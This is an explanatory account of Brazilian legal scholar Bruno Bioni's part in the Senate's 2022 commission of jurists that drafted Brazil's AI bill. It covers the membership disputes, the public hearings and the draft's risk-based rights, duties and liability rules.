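# Bruno Bioni and the Brazilian Senate's 2022 commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

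## Bioni, Data Privacy Brasil and the creation of the commission, 2019 to February 2022

Bruno Ricardo Bioni is a Brazilian legal scholar and a co-founder and director of Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation for teaching, research and campaigning on data protection and digital rights. In February 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate appointed Bioni and 17 other legal experts to a commission of jurists, a temporary advisory body, to draft a law on artificial intelligence. The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and the draft became Bill 2338/2023 (Bill 2338) in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. In October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

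Bioni was one of the eighteen commission members who share authorship of the 2022 draft. He could speak and vote on the commission, but membership alone is poor evidence that any particular article came from him.

### From data protection to AI

Bioni came to AI through data protection law. He earned a law degree from FMU, a private university centre in São Paulo, in 2011, then a master's (2016) and a doctorate (2021) from the University of São Paulo. FAPESP's *Bruno Ricardo Bioni*, a profile kept by São Paulo's state research foundation, gives these dates. He was also a visitor at the Council of Europe's data protection department, the European Data Protection Board and the University of Ottawa, according to a conference biography, CPDP's *Bruno Bioni*. An older biography, IAPP's *Bruno Bioni*, lists him as a legal adviser at NIC.br, which runs Brazil's .br domains.

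Bioni was already thinking about automated decisions in July 2016, when he spoke at a seminar in the Chamber of Deputies on the data protection bill then before it. His slides, Bioni (2016), in *Seminário Conjunto*, point out that a system can use anonymous data to sort people into groups and draw conclusions about each member, which a law that protects only identifiable people may not cover. The slides also use the phrase "risk based approach", but it seems to refer to how foreseeable it is that someone could re-identify the data, so there is little basis for reading it as a precursor to the later AI draft.

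He has since written one book on the role and limits of consent in data protection, and another on accountability, the duty of those who handle data to answer for how they do it. He also edited *Proteção de dados* (Bioni, 2022), a collection on the context and founding ideas of data protection law. The digital library of the Superior Court of Justice lists its preface under the name of Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who chaired the AI commission the same year. The two men evidently knew each other's work.

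In August 2021, Bioni also became a full member of the National Data Protection Council, which advises Brazil's data protection authority (the ANPD), in a seat for civil society. Bioni recounts in *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023* (2023) that Data Privacy Brasil's research association had nominated him. The council first met in November.

### Data Privacy Brasil and its money

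Data Privacy Brasil has two arms, a school and a non-profit research association. The school grew up in 2017 and 2018, when demand for training in privacy law was rising. In its report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil says it has trained 1,500 people in its main course, which lasts 58 hours. The association started at the end of 2019 with grants from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now. Bioni and Rafael Zanatta were its directors when the Senate set up the commission, and Mariana Rielli joined them in 2023.

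Before AI came up, the association had taken part in the case in which the Supreme Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right in itself, and in Senate hearings on the amendment that wrote this right into the constitution. It also belongs to the Rights in the Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, CDR), an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian digital-rights groups. This put Bioni, a director of the association, in an odd position in 2022, because the coalition was publicly criticising the make-up of the commission he sat on.

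The association's budget was R$2,786,500 in 2022 and R$3,758,800 in 2023. The main funders in 2022 were the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Access Now and Brazil's Instituto Clima e Sociedade. In 2023 they included Ford, Luminate, the New Venture Fund, the National Endowment for Democracy and Google.

| Source of revenue, 2022–2023 | Share | Share in the earlier period |
|---|---|---|
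| International NGOs and foundations | 83.9% | 64% |
| Brazilian NGOs | 9.5% | 15% |
| Companies | 6.6% | 21% |

These shares add up to 100%, so the accounts appear to exclude the school's course fees. The association's statutes cap company donations at 30% of revenue, and independent reviewers examined donations above R$200,000 in advance. Google was among the 2023 funders, but the association depended far more on foreign philanthropy, and there is little here to suggest that technology firms paid for a role in the drafting.

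The same report lists Bioni's appointment among the main results of the association's AI project. The Senate's president made the appointment, and organisations that answer to donors have reason to present such appointments as their own achievements.

### How Brazil wrote its earlier internet laws

In Brazil, government, business, academia and civil society often make internet policy together. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) traces this practice to the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), created in 1995. Nine of its 21 members come from government. Civil society, business, and the academic and technical community have four seats each.

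The drafting of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and duties online, extended this habit to legislation. An online consultation opened in 2009. Its first stage drew more than 800 comments, and a group of experts from several sectors, convened by the Ministry of Justice, reviewed them. In the second stage, the ministry put a draft online for 45 days, and anyone could comment on each article, read other people's comments and vote them up or down. The draft went to Congress in 2011 and became law three years later.

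The drafting of the 2018 data protection law, known as the LGPD, again used an online consultation. Bioni's 2016 slides refer to wording on anonymised data that was added to the bill after the consultation. Data Privacy Brasil later made a web documentary on the law's history.

Many of the people who later debated AI used these two laws as their standard of comparison. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar on the commission, thought the comparison risky. At the first meeting, in March 2022, he said that the earlier laws had rested on well-defined concepts, and that the concepts in AI were not yet as well defined. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records the speeches. Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD official and fellow commission member, wanted debate across sectors, as there had been for the earlier laws, and an AI law that preserved the gains of the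 LGPD.

### The three bills

By the end of 2021 the Senate had three AI bills before it. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced Bill 5051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo Bill 872/2021. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote the third, Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber passed in September 2021. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* names the three legislators and their parties, which were all different. All three bills consisted mainly of principles, so merging them would not by itself have produced detailed rules.

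Bill 21/2020 moved fast because the Chamber handled it under an urgency procedure, which shortens the usual stages so that the full house can vote sooner. García and Venturini describe it as the first AI bill in the region to get past the committee stage. In 2021 the Rights in the Network Coalition objected that the process had given the public few chances to take part. But Bismarck told the commission's first meeting that he and the bill's rapporteur, Deputy Luisa Canziani, had held rounds of debate, and he offered the commission the reports. Both accounts can be true, because holding some debates in the Chamber still falls far short of the process the Marco Civil went through.

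Critics also objected to the content of Bill 21/2020, which stated general principles and aims for AI but set few specific duties, rights or procedures. Bismarck said this was intentional. He had not wanted to foresee everything AI might involve, and he hoped the law would leave room for patents, university research and new wealth.

A researcher at IRIS, an internet research institute that belongs to the coalition, also thought the bill was deliberately thin, and condemned this. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022) argues that the fewer legal rules there are, the freer the market is to steer research towards private interests. The writer had managed the drafting of the Marco Civil at the Ministry of Justice and was speaking personally, so the article reflects the mood among the bill's critics rather than the coalition's formal position.

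The main dispute is over whether general principles can have any effect before someone attaches duties to them. Bismarck's side could argue that a detailed law on a young technology would soon be out of date. The critics could answer that a principle of fairness does not help a person wrongly refused a loan or a job by an automated system unless the law also provides a way to contest the decision.

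The future drafters disagreed on this. Clara Iglesias Keller asked for rights and procedures, not just principles, and urged caution about the existing text's encouragement of self-regulation. Filipe Medon warned against a law that merely repeated principles from international documents. But Fabrício da Mota Alves assured Bismarck that his proposal would have supporters on the commission.

### Act no. 4 and the commission's powers

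Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, responded with Act no. 4 of 17 February 2022. According to the Senate's official register (Senado Federal (2022)), its purpose was to support the drafting of a substitute bill, a single new text to replace the three already before the chamber. The act covers "principles, rules, guidelines and foundations" for developing and using AI, so the commission could go well beyond principles.

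Commissions of jurists are common in the Senate. Pacheco created one on the impeachment law in the same month, and another, jointly with the president of the Supreme Court, on administrative and tax procedure. These commissions write proposals but have no vote on the law. The AI commission's rules required it to deliver its report to Pacheco and to Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the bills. Senators could then adopt the text, rewrite it or take no action on it, and whatever they passed would go to the Chamber. According to the IRIS article, the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training to sit on such a commission. That restriction shaped the complaints about the AI commission's membership, which began before it had met.

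Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, took the chair. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was rapporteur, the member who assembles the draft and presents it to the others. Besides them and Bioni, the members were:

- Ana de Oliveira Frazão, Danilo Doneda, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer and Wederson Advincula Siqueira
- Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud and Frederico Quadros D'Almeida
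- Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Giorgetti Valente and Filipe Medon

Some of them worked for the state. Wimmer was at the ANPD, which might later enforce an AI law, and Pinheiro was on the Senate's staff.

The commission's rulebook, Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, helps explain how far individual members' contributions can be traced. Decisions needed a simple majority of the members present, and the chair broke ties. Members could suggest changes to the main text, and Mendes could merge suggestions that dealt with the same provision. Any member present could request a separate vote on an article, or on a single item within one, if a majority agreed to hold it. Members who disagreed could have their dissent entered in the minutes. An individual's influence on the text would therefore be visible mainly where members disagreed, since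 suggestions everyone supported would be absorbed into Mendes's draft.

The rulebook also set a different order of work from the Marco Civil's. The commission would collect outside contributions, hold an international seminar, and then write a draft, which its members would discuss and vote on before its release. The public would therefore have no chance to comment on the articles themselves, unlike in the ministry's 45-day consultation on the Marco Civil.

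The commission had 120 days from its first meeting on 30 March 2022 to finish its work, a term Cueva called very tight. Its timetable, which included a pause for the July recess, set the end of the work for 12 August. On 14 July the commission received another 120 days, as Cueva recalled in his closing speech (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Members approved the final text on 1 December. Doneda died three days later, and the other members presented the report to Pacheco on 6 December.

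Like everyone else, Bioni had three minutes to speak at the first meeting, and he used most of them on procedure. He pointed out that two of the three phases of work were for listening to people outside the commission. He hoped the seminar would bring in experience from the global South as well as from Europe and North America, because a regulatory model for Brazil had to fit Brazilian social and economic conditions. He spoke briefly about substance, saying that the law should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms, with a plural system of oversight and some provision for innovation, but he did not propose a specific rule.

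## The dispute over who sat on the commission and whom it heard, 2022

The first complaints about the commission's membership came from Bioni's own side of the debate. On 23 February 2022, six days after Pacheco set up the commission, the Rights in the Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede) sent an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, to Pacheco, Cueva and Senator Gomes. The coalition welcomed the commission as an important place for debate but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and that Pacheco had chosen its members without taking account of Brazil's regions or the people whom AI systems affect.

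The coalition argued that AI can strengthen discrimination by race, gender, sexual orientation and class, so the groups most exposed to it should help design the law. It also thought that much of the subject lay outside law, since sorting uses of AI by risk or dealing with opaque systems takes computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well as lawyers. In its letter, the coalition added that AI is about more than data governance. It named no commission member, but the remark fits a commission on which Bioni, Doneda and Wimmer all had a background in data protection.

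The coalition's requests had mixed results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| New members with technical and interdisciplinary knowledge, chosen with attention to gender, regional, racial and ethnic parity | Not met. The membership stayed at the original 18. |
| Thematic groups of specialists from other fields | Not met in that form. Outside specialists took part as speakers or sent in written comments. |
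| Public hearings across sectors and disciplines | Met, with 12 panels, although lawyers predominated among the academics. |
| Regional balance at the hearings | Largely not met. São Paulo, Brasília and Rio de Janeiro supplied 40 of the 50 speakers listed under Brazilian cities. |
| Gender and racial parity at the hearings | Unknown. The Senate published no figures. |

The rule that members must have legal training explains why Pacheco appointed no computer scientists, but not why he appointed no Black or Indigenous jurists.

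García and Venturini cite reports, made at the time, that the commission held the hearings in response to the criticism. The dates fit, since the letter came five weeks before the commission's first meeting. But the commission might have held hearings anyway. Guests who spoke for 15 minutes also had much less power than members who voted on the text.

Data Privacy Brasil's research association signed the letter, although Bioni was one of its directors. The letter lists only organisations as signatories, so it doesn't show whether Bioni had a say in the decision. Signing did not threaten his seat, because the coalition asked Pacheco to add members, not to remove any. The association may have been willing to criticise a process that had favoured it or, less generously, may have had little to lose by doing so.

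### Industry's complaints

There seems to be no documented complaint from industry in 2022 or 2023 about who sat on the commission, though someone may well have made one. At the hearings, Samanta Oliveira, who worked for the online marketplace Mercado Livre and spoke for the trade association ABO2O, congratulated the commission and called the process democratic. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, the head of the technology companies' association Brasscom, said his organization was glad to have been remembered. Invited speakers seldom criticize the people who invited them, however, so these remarks are weak evidence of what business lobbies thought of the 18 members.

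The published complaint, in an article on RedeGN, is that the commission wrote a new bill instead of building on Bill 21/2020 and that it did not justify this in its final report. The article suggests rivalry between legislators or a climate of hostility to big technology companies as possible explanations.

Cueva had criticised Bill 21/2020 in public before the drafting began. Opening the international seminar on 9 June, he agreed with critics that the bill was too vague to apply to concrete cases. He also objected to its preference for fault-based liability, under which a victim normally has to show that the system's developer or operator was at fault. Both objections were reasons to rewrite the bill substantially, whether or not the final report repeated them.

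### The hearings

The commission held 12 panels over four days, with 61 speakers. The Chamber had held only three public hearings on Bill 21/2020, according to García and Venturini, who also recorded how many views each day's video had on the Senate's YouTube channel:

| Date (2022) | Subjects of the panels | Speakers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | What to regulate; models of regulation; foundations and principles | 15 | 3,454 |
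| 29 April | Economic and social benefits; experience in particular sectors; degrees of risk | 16 | 2,901 |
| 12 May | Bias and discrimination; safety, accuracy and transparency; rights and duties | 13 | 2,017 |
| 13 May | Civil liability; supervisory bodies; codes of ethics, impact assessments and other tools | 17 | 1,226 |

Each speaker had 15 minutes, and a discussion of about half an hour followed. At the start of the first day, the members voted to let people take part online (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022).

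The first panel already included some expertise from outside law. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, introduced himself as an outsider to the legal field and raised questions instead of making proposals. One was what a law on self-driving cars would regulate: the vehicle's electronics, the vision algorithms, the voice commands or its behaviour in traffic. He thought AI needed regulation, as medicines do, but he worried about the speed of the Brazilian process.

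Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS-Rio), wanted a scale of rules, from forbidden uses to uses the state should encourage. He drew on the European Union's proposed AI law but warned against copying its categories. Police use of facial recognition, for instance, raises a different debate in Brazil because of the country's structural racism.

### Bioni's panel

Bioni and Thiago Sombra moderated the fifth panel, on 29 April, which covered experience in particular sectors, including public security, industry and the protection of children. (The transcript attributes Bioni's opening words to another Bruno, who was one of the guests.) The speakers came from three business associations (the banks' federation Febraban, the industrial lobby CNI, and Brasscom), the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana, and ABDI, an industrial development agency linked to the Ministry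 of the Economy. The programme also listed a researcher from O Panóptico, but Bioni noted that nobody could attend to speak on public security. Estela Aranha, another commission member, regretted that the subject had received so little attention.

Much of what Bioni said was procedural. He thanked CNI for the view of an industry that cuts across sectors. When Gallindo proposed an advisory council for AI modelled on the Internet Steering Committee, Bioni linked the idea to how that committee works and to the data protection law's provisions on co-regulation, in which companies and the state share the job of making rules.

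Bioni then asked the speakers for their opinion of two bans in the European proposal and the exceptions to them, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* of 29 April. One ban covered AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children. The other covered real-time remote biometric identification, in practice mostly facial recognition, used in public spaces to keep order.

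The answers on facial recognition differed sharply:

- Gallindo said that continuous monitoring of the whole population was unthinkable, but that a judge might authorise the technology in a criminal case. He stressed that this was his own conjecture and not Brasscom's position.
- Pedro Hartung of Instituto Alana replied that a judge's permission would not make an unreliable technology reliable, and that misidentification damages a young person's ability to mount a defence.
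- Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban thought it premature to condemn a system without looking at its purpose. Banks, she said, depend on accurate identification to prevent fraud.

Yamaji's example does not really count against the ban as Bioni had described it, because a bank that checks a customer's identity is not scanning a public space to keep order. It does show why industry cared about the wording, since a loosely drafted ban on biometric identification could cover both. Bioni gave no opinion in this exchange. He evidently thought outright bans deserved the panel's time, but his question alone does not show that he supported them.

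The day's clearest disagreement about when to regulate came on the same panel. Gallindo said that advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation, and that rules should, where possible, wait until a technology has matured. Aranha answered that this depends on the harm. If money can make up for the loss, a claim for damages afterwards may be enough. If the harm is irreversible or spreads through society, the state has to act beforehand, with licences, extensive testing or even a ban. Gallindo largely accepted this, saying that hydroelectric and nuclear power both produce electricity but nobody would regulate them in the same way. By the end they agreed that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though this left open which uses need rules in advance.

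CNI's Gianna Sagazio spoke in more general terms. She acknowledged that algorithms fail and can reproduce prejudice, and asked for a cautious law that would protect people without holding back innovation. She also offered to consult CNI's companies on any specific question the commission sent.

### Speakers from Data Privacy Brasil and the coalition

Two people from Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at the hearings. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who taught there, was on the panel about degrees of risk. Rafael Zanatta, Bioni's fellow director, was on the panel about supervisory bodies on 13 May. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists Zanatta among that day's speakers and Bioni as attending online.

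Gomes asked the commission to include algorithmic impact assessments in its text. In such an assessment, an organisation documents how an AI system may affect people's rights and how it will prevent or reduce harm. Gomes said that Bill 21/2020 and Bill 872/2021 mentioned managing or mitigating risk but set out no procedure for doing so. She wanted developers to do the assessment while building a system, before it reached the market. She also warned that some organisations treat assessments as a checklist, which can satisfy the law without preventing any harm.

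Others asked for much the same. On 12 May Jamila Venturini, co-director of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, argued that public bodies should have to study the effects on human rights before they use AI, and should consult the groups at risk. Gomes's appearance alone is therefore not enough to credit Data Privacy Brasil with any impact assessment in a later text.

Individual members of the commission seem to have brought in guests. Priscila Lauande Rodrigues, a labour lawyer, thanked Aranha in particular for her invitation. But the number of speakers from Data Privacy Brasil does not suggest that Bioni's seat got his colleagues special treatment, since ITS-Rio and the Recife research institute IP.rec also had two each. All three organisations had signed the February letter, as had Instituto Alana, so signing it evidently did not keep critics off the panels.

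The panel on bias and discrimination came closest to what the letter had asked for. Venturini described Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system that uses the records of families in social programmes to predict which children are at risk. Few wealthy families appear in those records, so its design directs the state's attention to the poor. She also cited research on Brazil's emergency aid during the pandemic, in which an algorithm decided who received money and people it refused had no administrative appeal, so many went to court.

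Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism and a member of the coalition, objected to the principle of technological neutrality in the existing bill. He argued that technology reflects the setting in which people build and use it, and that a law assuming otherwise makes it harder to debate which technologies Brazil wants.

Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* of 12 May show that Venturini ended by asking the commission for more time and more participants. Senator Gomes announced the 120-day extension at the seminar on 9 June, earlier than the date Cueva later gave. But he also said that the seminar ended the information-gathering stage, so the extra months went mainly to study and drafting.

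Some of the argument about race did reach the rapporteur, Mendes, who was writing the draft. At the same seminar, Mendes said the hearings had shown how inequality, discrimination and structural racism can make AI's risks worse in Brazil, and that the commission would have to take this into account. These remarks are better evidence that members listened than the number of panels is, but they did not commit the commission to any specific provision.

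### The June seminar

The international seminar took place on 9 and 10 June, with 26 speakers on seven panels. Thirteen came from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from Latin America outside Brazil, one from Africa and none from Asia. So the seminar brought in little of the experience from the global South that Bioni had hoped for.

Seven of the 11 Europeans came from universities and two from the European Commission. García and Venturini find this relevant because the European Union was debating its own AI law at the time. One of the academics was Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* of 9 June, he argued that company self-regulation was not enough and that the law should forbid biometric surveillance of citizens. The only other Latin American speaker came from Derechos Digitales, Venturini's organisation.

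### Counting the participants

García and Venturini took the speakers' names from the Senate's website and the written submissions from an annex to the commission's final report. Senate staff had sorted the submissions by sector, and the researchers used the same categories for the speakers, based on their published affiliations. They also added the city and country of each institution. They did not count race or gender, because the Senate had published no data and guessing from names would have been unreliable. So they could not test the final report's statement that the speakers had multiple racial and gender identities.

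| Sector | Hearings | Seminar | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 11 (42%) | 13 (12%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 5 (19%) | 37 (35%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 6 (23%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 4 (15%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 (29%) |
| Total entries | 63 | 26 | 105 |

The hearings column adds up to 63, although only 61 people spoke, because the researchers counted anyone with posts in two sectors once in each. The same practice probably explains why 103 written submissions became 105 entries. Senado Federal reports 102 submissions. It is unclear why this is one fewer than 103, but none of these discrepancies changes the overall picture.

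Venturini had spoken at the hearings and asked for wider participation, so she was not a neutral observer. This matters little for the study's counts, which anyone can check against the public lists, but more for its conclusion that civil society was under-represented, which depends on what share one thinks it should have had.

The commission chose who spoke at the hearings, so the first column mostly reflects whom its members wanted to hear. They favoured academics, most of them from law. Anyone could send in a written comment, so the last column reflects who knew about the process and had the staff and time to respond. Business was well ahead in the written comments, sending about half of them excluding those from individuals, compared with 30% of the entries at the hearings. The comparison is rough, because most of the "individuals" belonged to some institution, but it suggests that the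 commission reduced the weight of business by choosing the speakers.

Businesses also made most of their written submissions through organised groups, with associations and chambers accounting for 32 of the 37. The contributors included banks, insurers, software and telecoms firms, Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made 19 submissions, of which four came from the Rights in the Network Coalition itself and only four from organisations with interests well beyond technology, among them an association of Black jurists and the consumer group Idec. Trade unions submitted nothing. García and Venturini attributed the gap to differences in money, staff and awareness of the process, which is plausible, although they had no data on what anyone spent.

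Industry could complain that academia and civil society together made up 62% of the entries at the hearings, and civil society could complain that business sent in nearly twice as many submissions as it did. But adding academics to civil society assumes that they agreed with it, and academics do not all share one view. The Senate's commission was unusually inclined to listen to academics. At the Chamber's hearings in 2025, the technical and scientific community had only 15% and the private sector 33%, by the count of Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

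Attendance is a poor measure of influence. A simple count gives equal weight to a submission from CNI, one from a single start-up and a letter on behalf of 50 organisations. A speaker may also persuade nobody, and the commission may copy a well-drafted article it received by email straight into its text. Establishing influence would require finding a specific request, checking whether others had made it too, and comparing it with the wording the commission adopted.

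## The December 2022 draft and Bioni's case for it, to October 2023

The commission unanimously approved its final report on 1 December 2022. Cueva asked whether anyone wanted to discuss the text, and nobody did. Mendes said the members had built the text together and that there had been no dissent, according to the meeting's transcript, Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna* (2022). The members had evidently argued in private, since Cueva remarked five days later that they had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones (Senado Federal, *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna*, 2022). The minutes therefore record no dissents that would show what each member wanted.

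On 18 May 2022, after the hearings, the commission split the drafting among five subgroups. Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment. Keller coordinated concepts and principles, Wimmer rights and governance, Valente innovation, and Doneda supervision. Mendes said that the coordinators had produced chapters of the draft. According to a footnote in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), Bioni had thanked Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, two researchers at Data Privacy Brasil's research association, for their help.

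If Bioni and his organisation influenced the draft, it was most likely in Articles 13 to 18, on risk, and 22 to 26, on impact assessments. They had some practice in drafting, since Data Privacy Brasil (2021) had submitted a note with a table of suggested wording after Bioni spoke at a Chamber hearing on Bill 21/2020. But coordinating a subgroup did not necessarily mean writing its articles, because every member could take part in every subgroup and Mendes merged the results.

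### From the draft to Bill 2338

On 6 December, the members gave Pacheco a report of more than 900 pages, which included a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco introduced the draft law as Bill 2338 on 3 May 2023.

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, changed almost nothing in the commission's draft. He corrected grammar and numbering, and only one edit looks like it could matter in a close case. Article 18 lists criteria for adding uses of AI to the risk lists, and Pacheco changed one of them from a high potential for "material and moral" harm to "material or moral", which is easier to meet. He also introduced the text as a new bill, although the commission had written it as a substitute for the three existing ones.

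Pacheco's written justification borrows heavily from the commission's explanatory memorandum but leaves out the statements that racism is central among Brazil's structural inequalities and that the law should not be a transplant of foreign rules. These omissions don't change any of the bill's articles.

### Rights, risk levels and penalties

The draft puts duties on suppliers, who develop an AI system or have one developed under their own name, and on operators, who use it for more than private purposes. People whom a system affects have rights against both:

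- Before they use the system, they must receive clear information about it, including whether it makes automated decisions and what kinds of personal data it uses (Article 7).
- They can ask for an explanation of a decision, free of charge. The answer is due within 15 days, with one possible extension of the same length (Article 8).
- If the decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests, they can contest it and ask for human review (Articles 9 and 10). Where human review is provably impossible, the operator must find another effective way to re-examine the decision.
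- They have a right to fair treatment. Article 12 forbids discriminatory systems, including those whose criteria look neutral but put a particular group at a disadvantage.

The companies' duties depend mainly on risk. Under Article 13, the supplier must assess every system and classify its risk before putting it on the market. The main check on suppliers rating their own systems too low is the authority's power to reclassify them.

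Article 14 bans three uses of AI. It prohibits subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves or others, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children. It also prohibits universal scoring of citizens by the state, but only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, access to essential services, health care, policing and border control.

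High-risk systems need testing, automatic logs, human oversight and measures against bias (Article 20). They also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which has four stages: preparing, identifying the risks, reducing them and monitoring. It must cover how likely and how serious the possible harms are, how many people they could reach, and what risk remains after the precautions. Where harm could be irreversible, the assessors must also consider incomplete or speculative evidence. The conclusions, except for trade secrets, go into a public database. The company's own staff may do the assessment if they are independent enough, unless the authority requires outsiders.

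Article 27 ties civil liability to the same scale. For high-risk and banned systems, suppliers and operators are liable for their share of the damage even if nobody was at fault. For all other systems, the draft presumes they are at fault unless they prove otherwise.

The executive branch would choose a central authority to enforce the law alongside sector regulators (Articles 32 to 34). Penalties under the draft range from a warning to suspension of the AI system. Fines would be capped at R$50 million per violation and, for a private company, also at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil (Article 36). The R$50 million cap is the lower limit for any group with Brazilian revenue above R$2.5 billion, which is generous to the largest technology firms.

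Bill 21/2020 had few of these provisions. In a technical note on Bill 2338 for the Rights in the Network Coalition, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) point out that the earlier bill had no impact assessment and left victims to prove fault in systems that even developers struggle to understand. Raquel Saraiva of IP.rec had told the 2022 hearings that the earlier bill also had no penalties. Both texts keep the strict liability of consumer law, as Mendes noted, so the change in liability matters most outside consumer relations, for example when an employer rejects a job applicant.

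### The hiring program and the chatbot

Bioni explained this design to senators on 17 October 2023, at a hearing of the temporary committee (CTIA) that was examining the bill. He compared software that screens job applicants with a chatbot on a website. Both might use the same technology, sometimes with the same technical parameters, but only the first can affect someone's access to work. Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) contains his remarks, which did not go through the articles. They would apply roughly as follows, if the chatbot only answers a shop's customers:

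| Duty or right | Hiring software | Website chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale (Art. 13) | Yes, with high risk as the result | Yes, and the supplier keeps a record of the lower rating |
| Information before use (Art. 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation (Art. 8) | Yes | Yes, if it makes a decision, prediction or recommendation |
| Contesting and human review (Arts. 9–10) | Yes | Only if the result significantly affects the person |
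| Basic governance, such as data security (Art. 19) | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, logs and human oversight (Art. 20) | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment (Arts. 22–26) | Yes | No |
| Liability (Arts. 27 and 29) | Without fault | Presumed fault, or consumer law where it applies |

An applicant rejected by the program can ask which criteria it used, where its data came from and how much each factor counted. If the program marked her down for her postcode, and this put Black applicants at a disadvantage, she can contest the result as indirect discrimination and ask for a person to review her application. If she sues, she must still show that the system caused her damage, but not that the software firm or the employer was careless.

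The chatbot's supplier has far less to do. But if the shop used the same chatbot to filter job applications, the chatbot would become a high-risk system under Article 17, and everything in the first column would apply. The draft regulates how a system is used, an approach the speakers on Bioni's panel had agreed on in April 2022.

The example also shows that the draft has two separate tests. The company's heavier duties depend on whether the use is on the list in Article 17, while the right to contest a decision depends on how much it affects the person. If a chatbot wrongly refused a customer a large refund, its use might not be on the list, but she could still have a right to human review.

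### Bioni's arguments and the objections

Bioni argued that Brazil could both protect people and give companies predictable rules. He said so when the commission delivered its report. In May 2023, he and Zanatta repeated the point in *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, praising the bill for avoiding "false trade-offs". He explained his position more fully to senators at a hearing in October. All five speakers there had sat on the commission, so no outside critic was present to answer him.

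Bioni first answered the complaint that the bill was too detailed. He argued that a principle of non-discrimination would be useless without rights to explanation and transparency, or impact assessments, to put it into practice. Most speakers at the 2022 hearings had taken a similar view, although the commission had chosen them. The final report names 12 who wanted more than a declaration of principles and four who preferred to keep the law general. One of the four, the law professor Caitlin Mulholland, thought that going beyond principles would be premature. Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer, advised against spelling out rights in detail.

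Bioni makes a good argument against a law with no procedures, but it does not show that Brazil needed as many as the draft contained. Someone could accept the right to an explanation and still doubt that a statute should require developers of high-risk systems to have an inclusive team, as Article 20 does.

Bioni also defended the bill's mixture of risk levels and individual rights, in which some risks are non-negotiable and others call for greater care. Here the objection was that the commission had borrowed too much. The article on RedeGN described the jurists' bill as strongly inspired by a model that had itself drawn criticism, most likely the European Union's. The bill's wording partly supports this objection. Parts of Articles 17 and 18, which come from the area Bioni coordinated, call natural persons "pessoas singulares", the usual term in Portugal, while the rest of the bill uses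 the Brazilian "pessoas naturais". This suggests that the drafters took some items from the Portuguese version of the EU proposal.

But the draft is not simply a copy, since its definitions of discrimination come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism and its liability rules continue a Brazilian tradition of consumer protection. Bioni considered some resemblance an advantage. He told senators that the data protection law had succeeded partly because Congress started from a text in line with debates abroad.

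Bioni stressed that the bill did not fix the risk lists permanently. The authority could revise them after consulting the sector regulator and the public, and he thought this wide participation would make it harder for any one interest to capture the process. In December 2022, Mendes had instead emphasised certainty, saying that the high-risk list was not merely illustrative because companies needed to know where they stood. The two positions are compatible if the list is exhaustive at any given time but the authority can extend it later, though a company planning a product over several years would still face some uncertainty. Article 18 also covers only the addition of new uses and does not expressly let the authority remove any, so the revisions Bioni praised might mostly add uses.

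Bioni called it a trap to treat a central authority as a rival to sector regulation. One body would set minimum standards for everyone, and the banking or health regulators could build on them. Mendes argued, more practically, that someone has to receive the impact assessments and update the lists. This seems right, but the draft does not name that body or include a procedure for settling disagreements between it and a sector regulator. Bioni conceded that the bill should better define the authority's own accountability duties.

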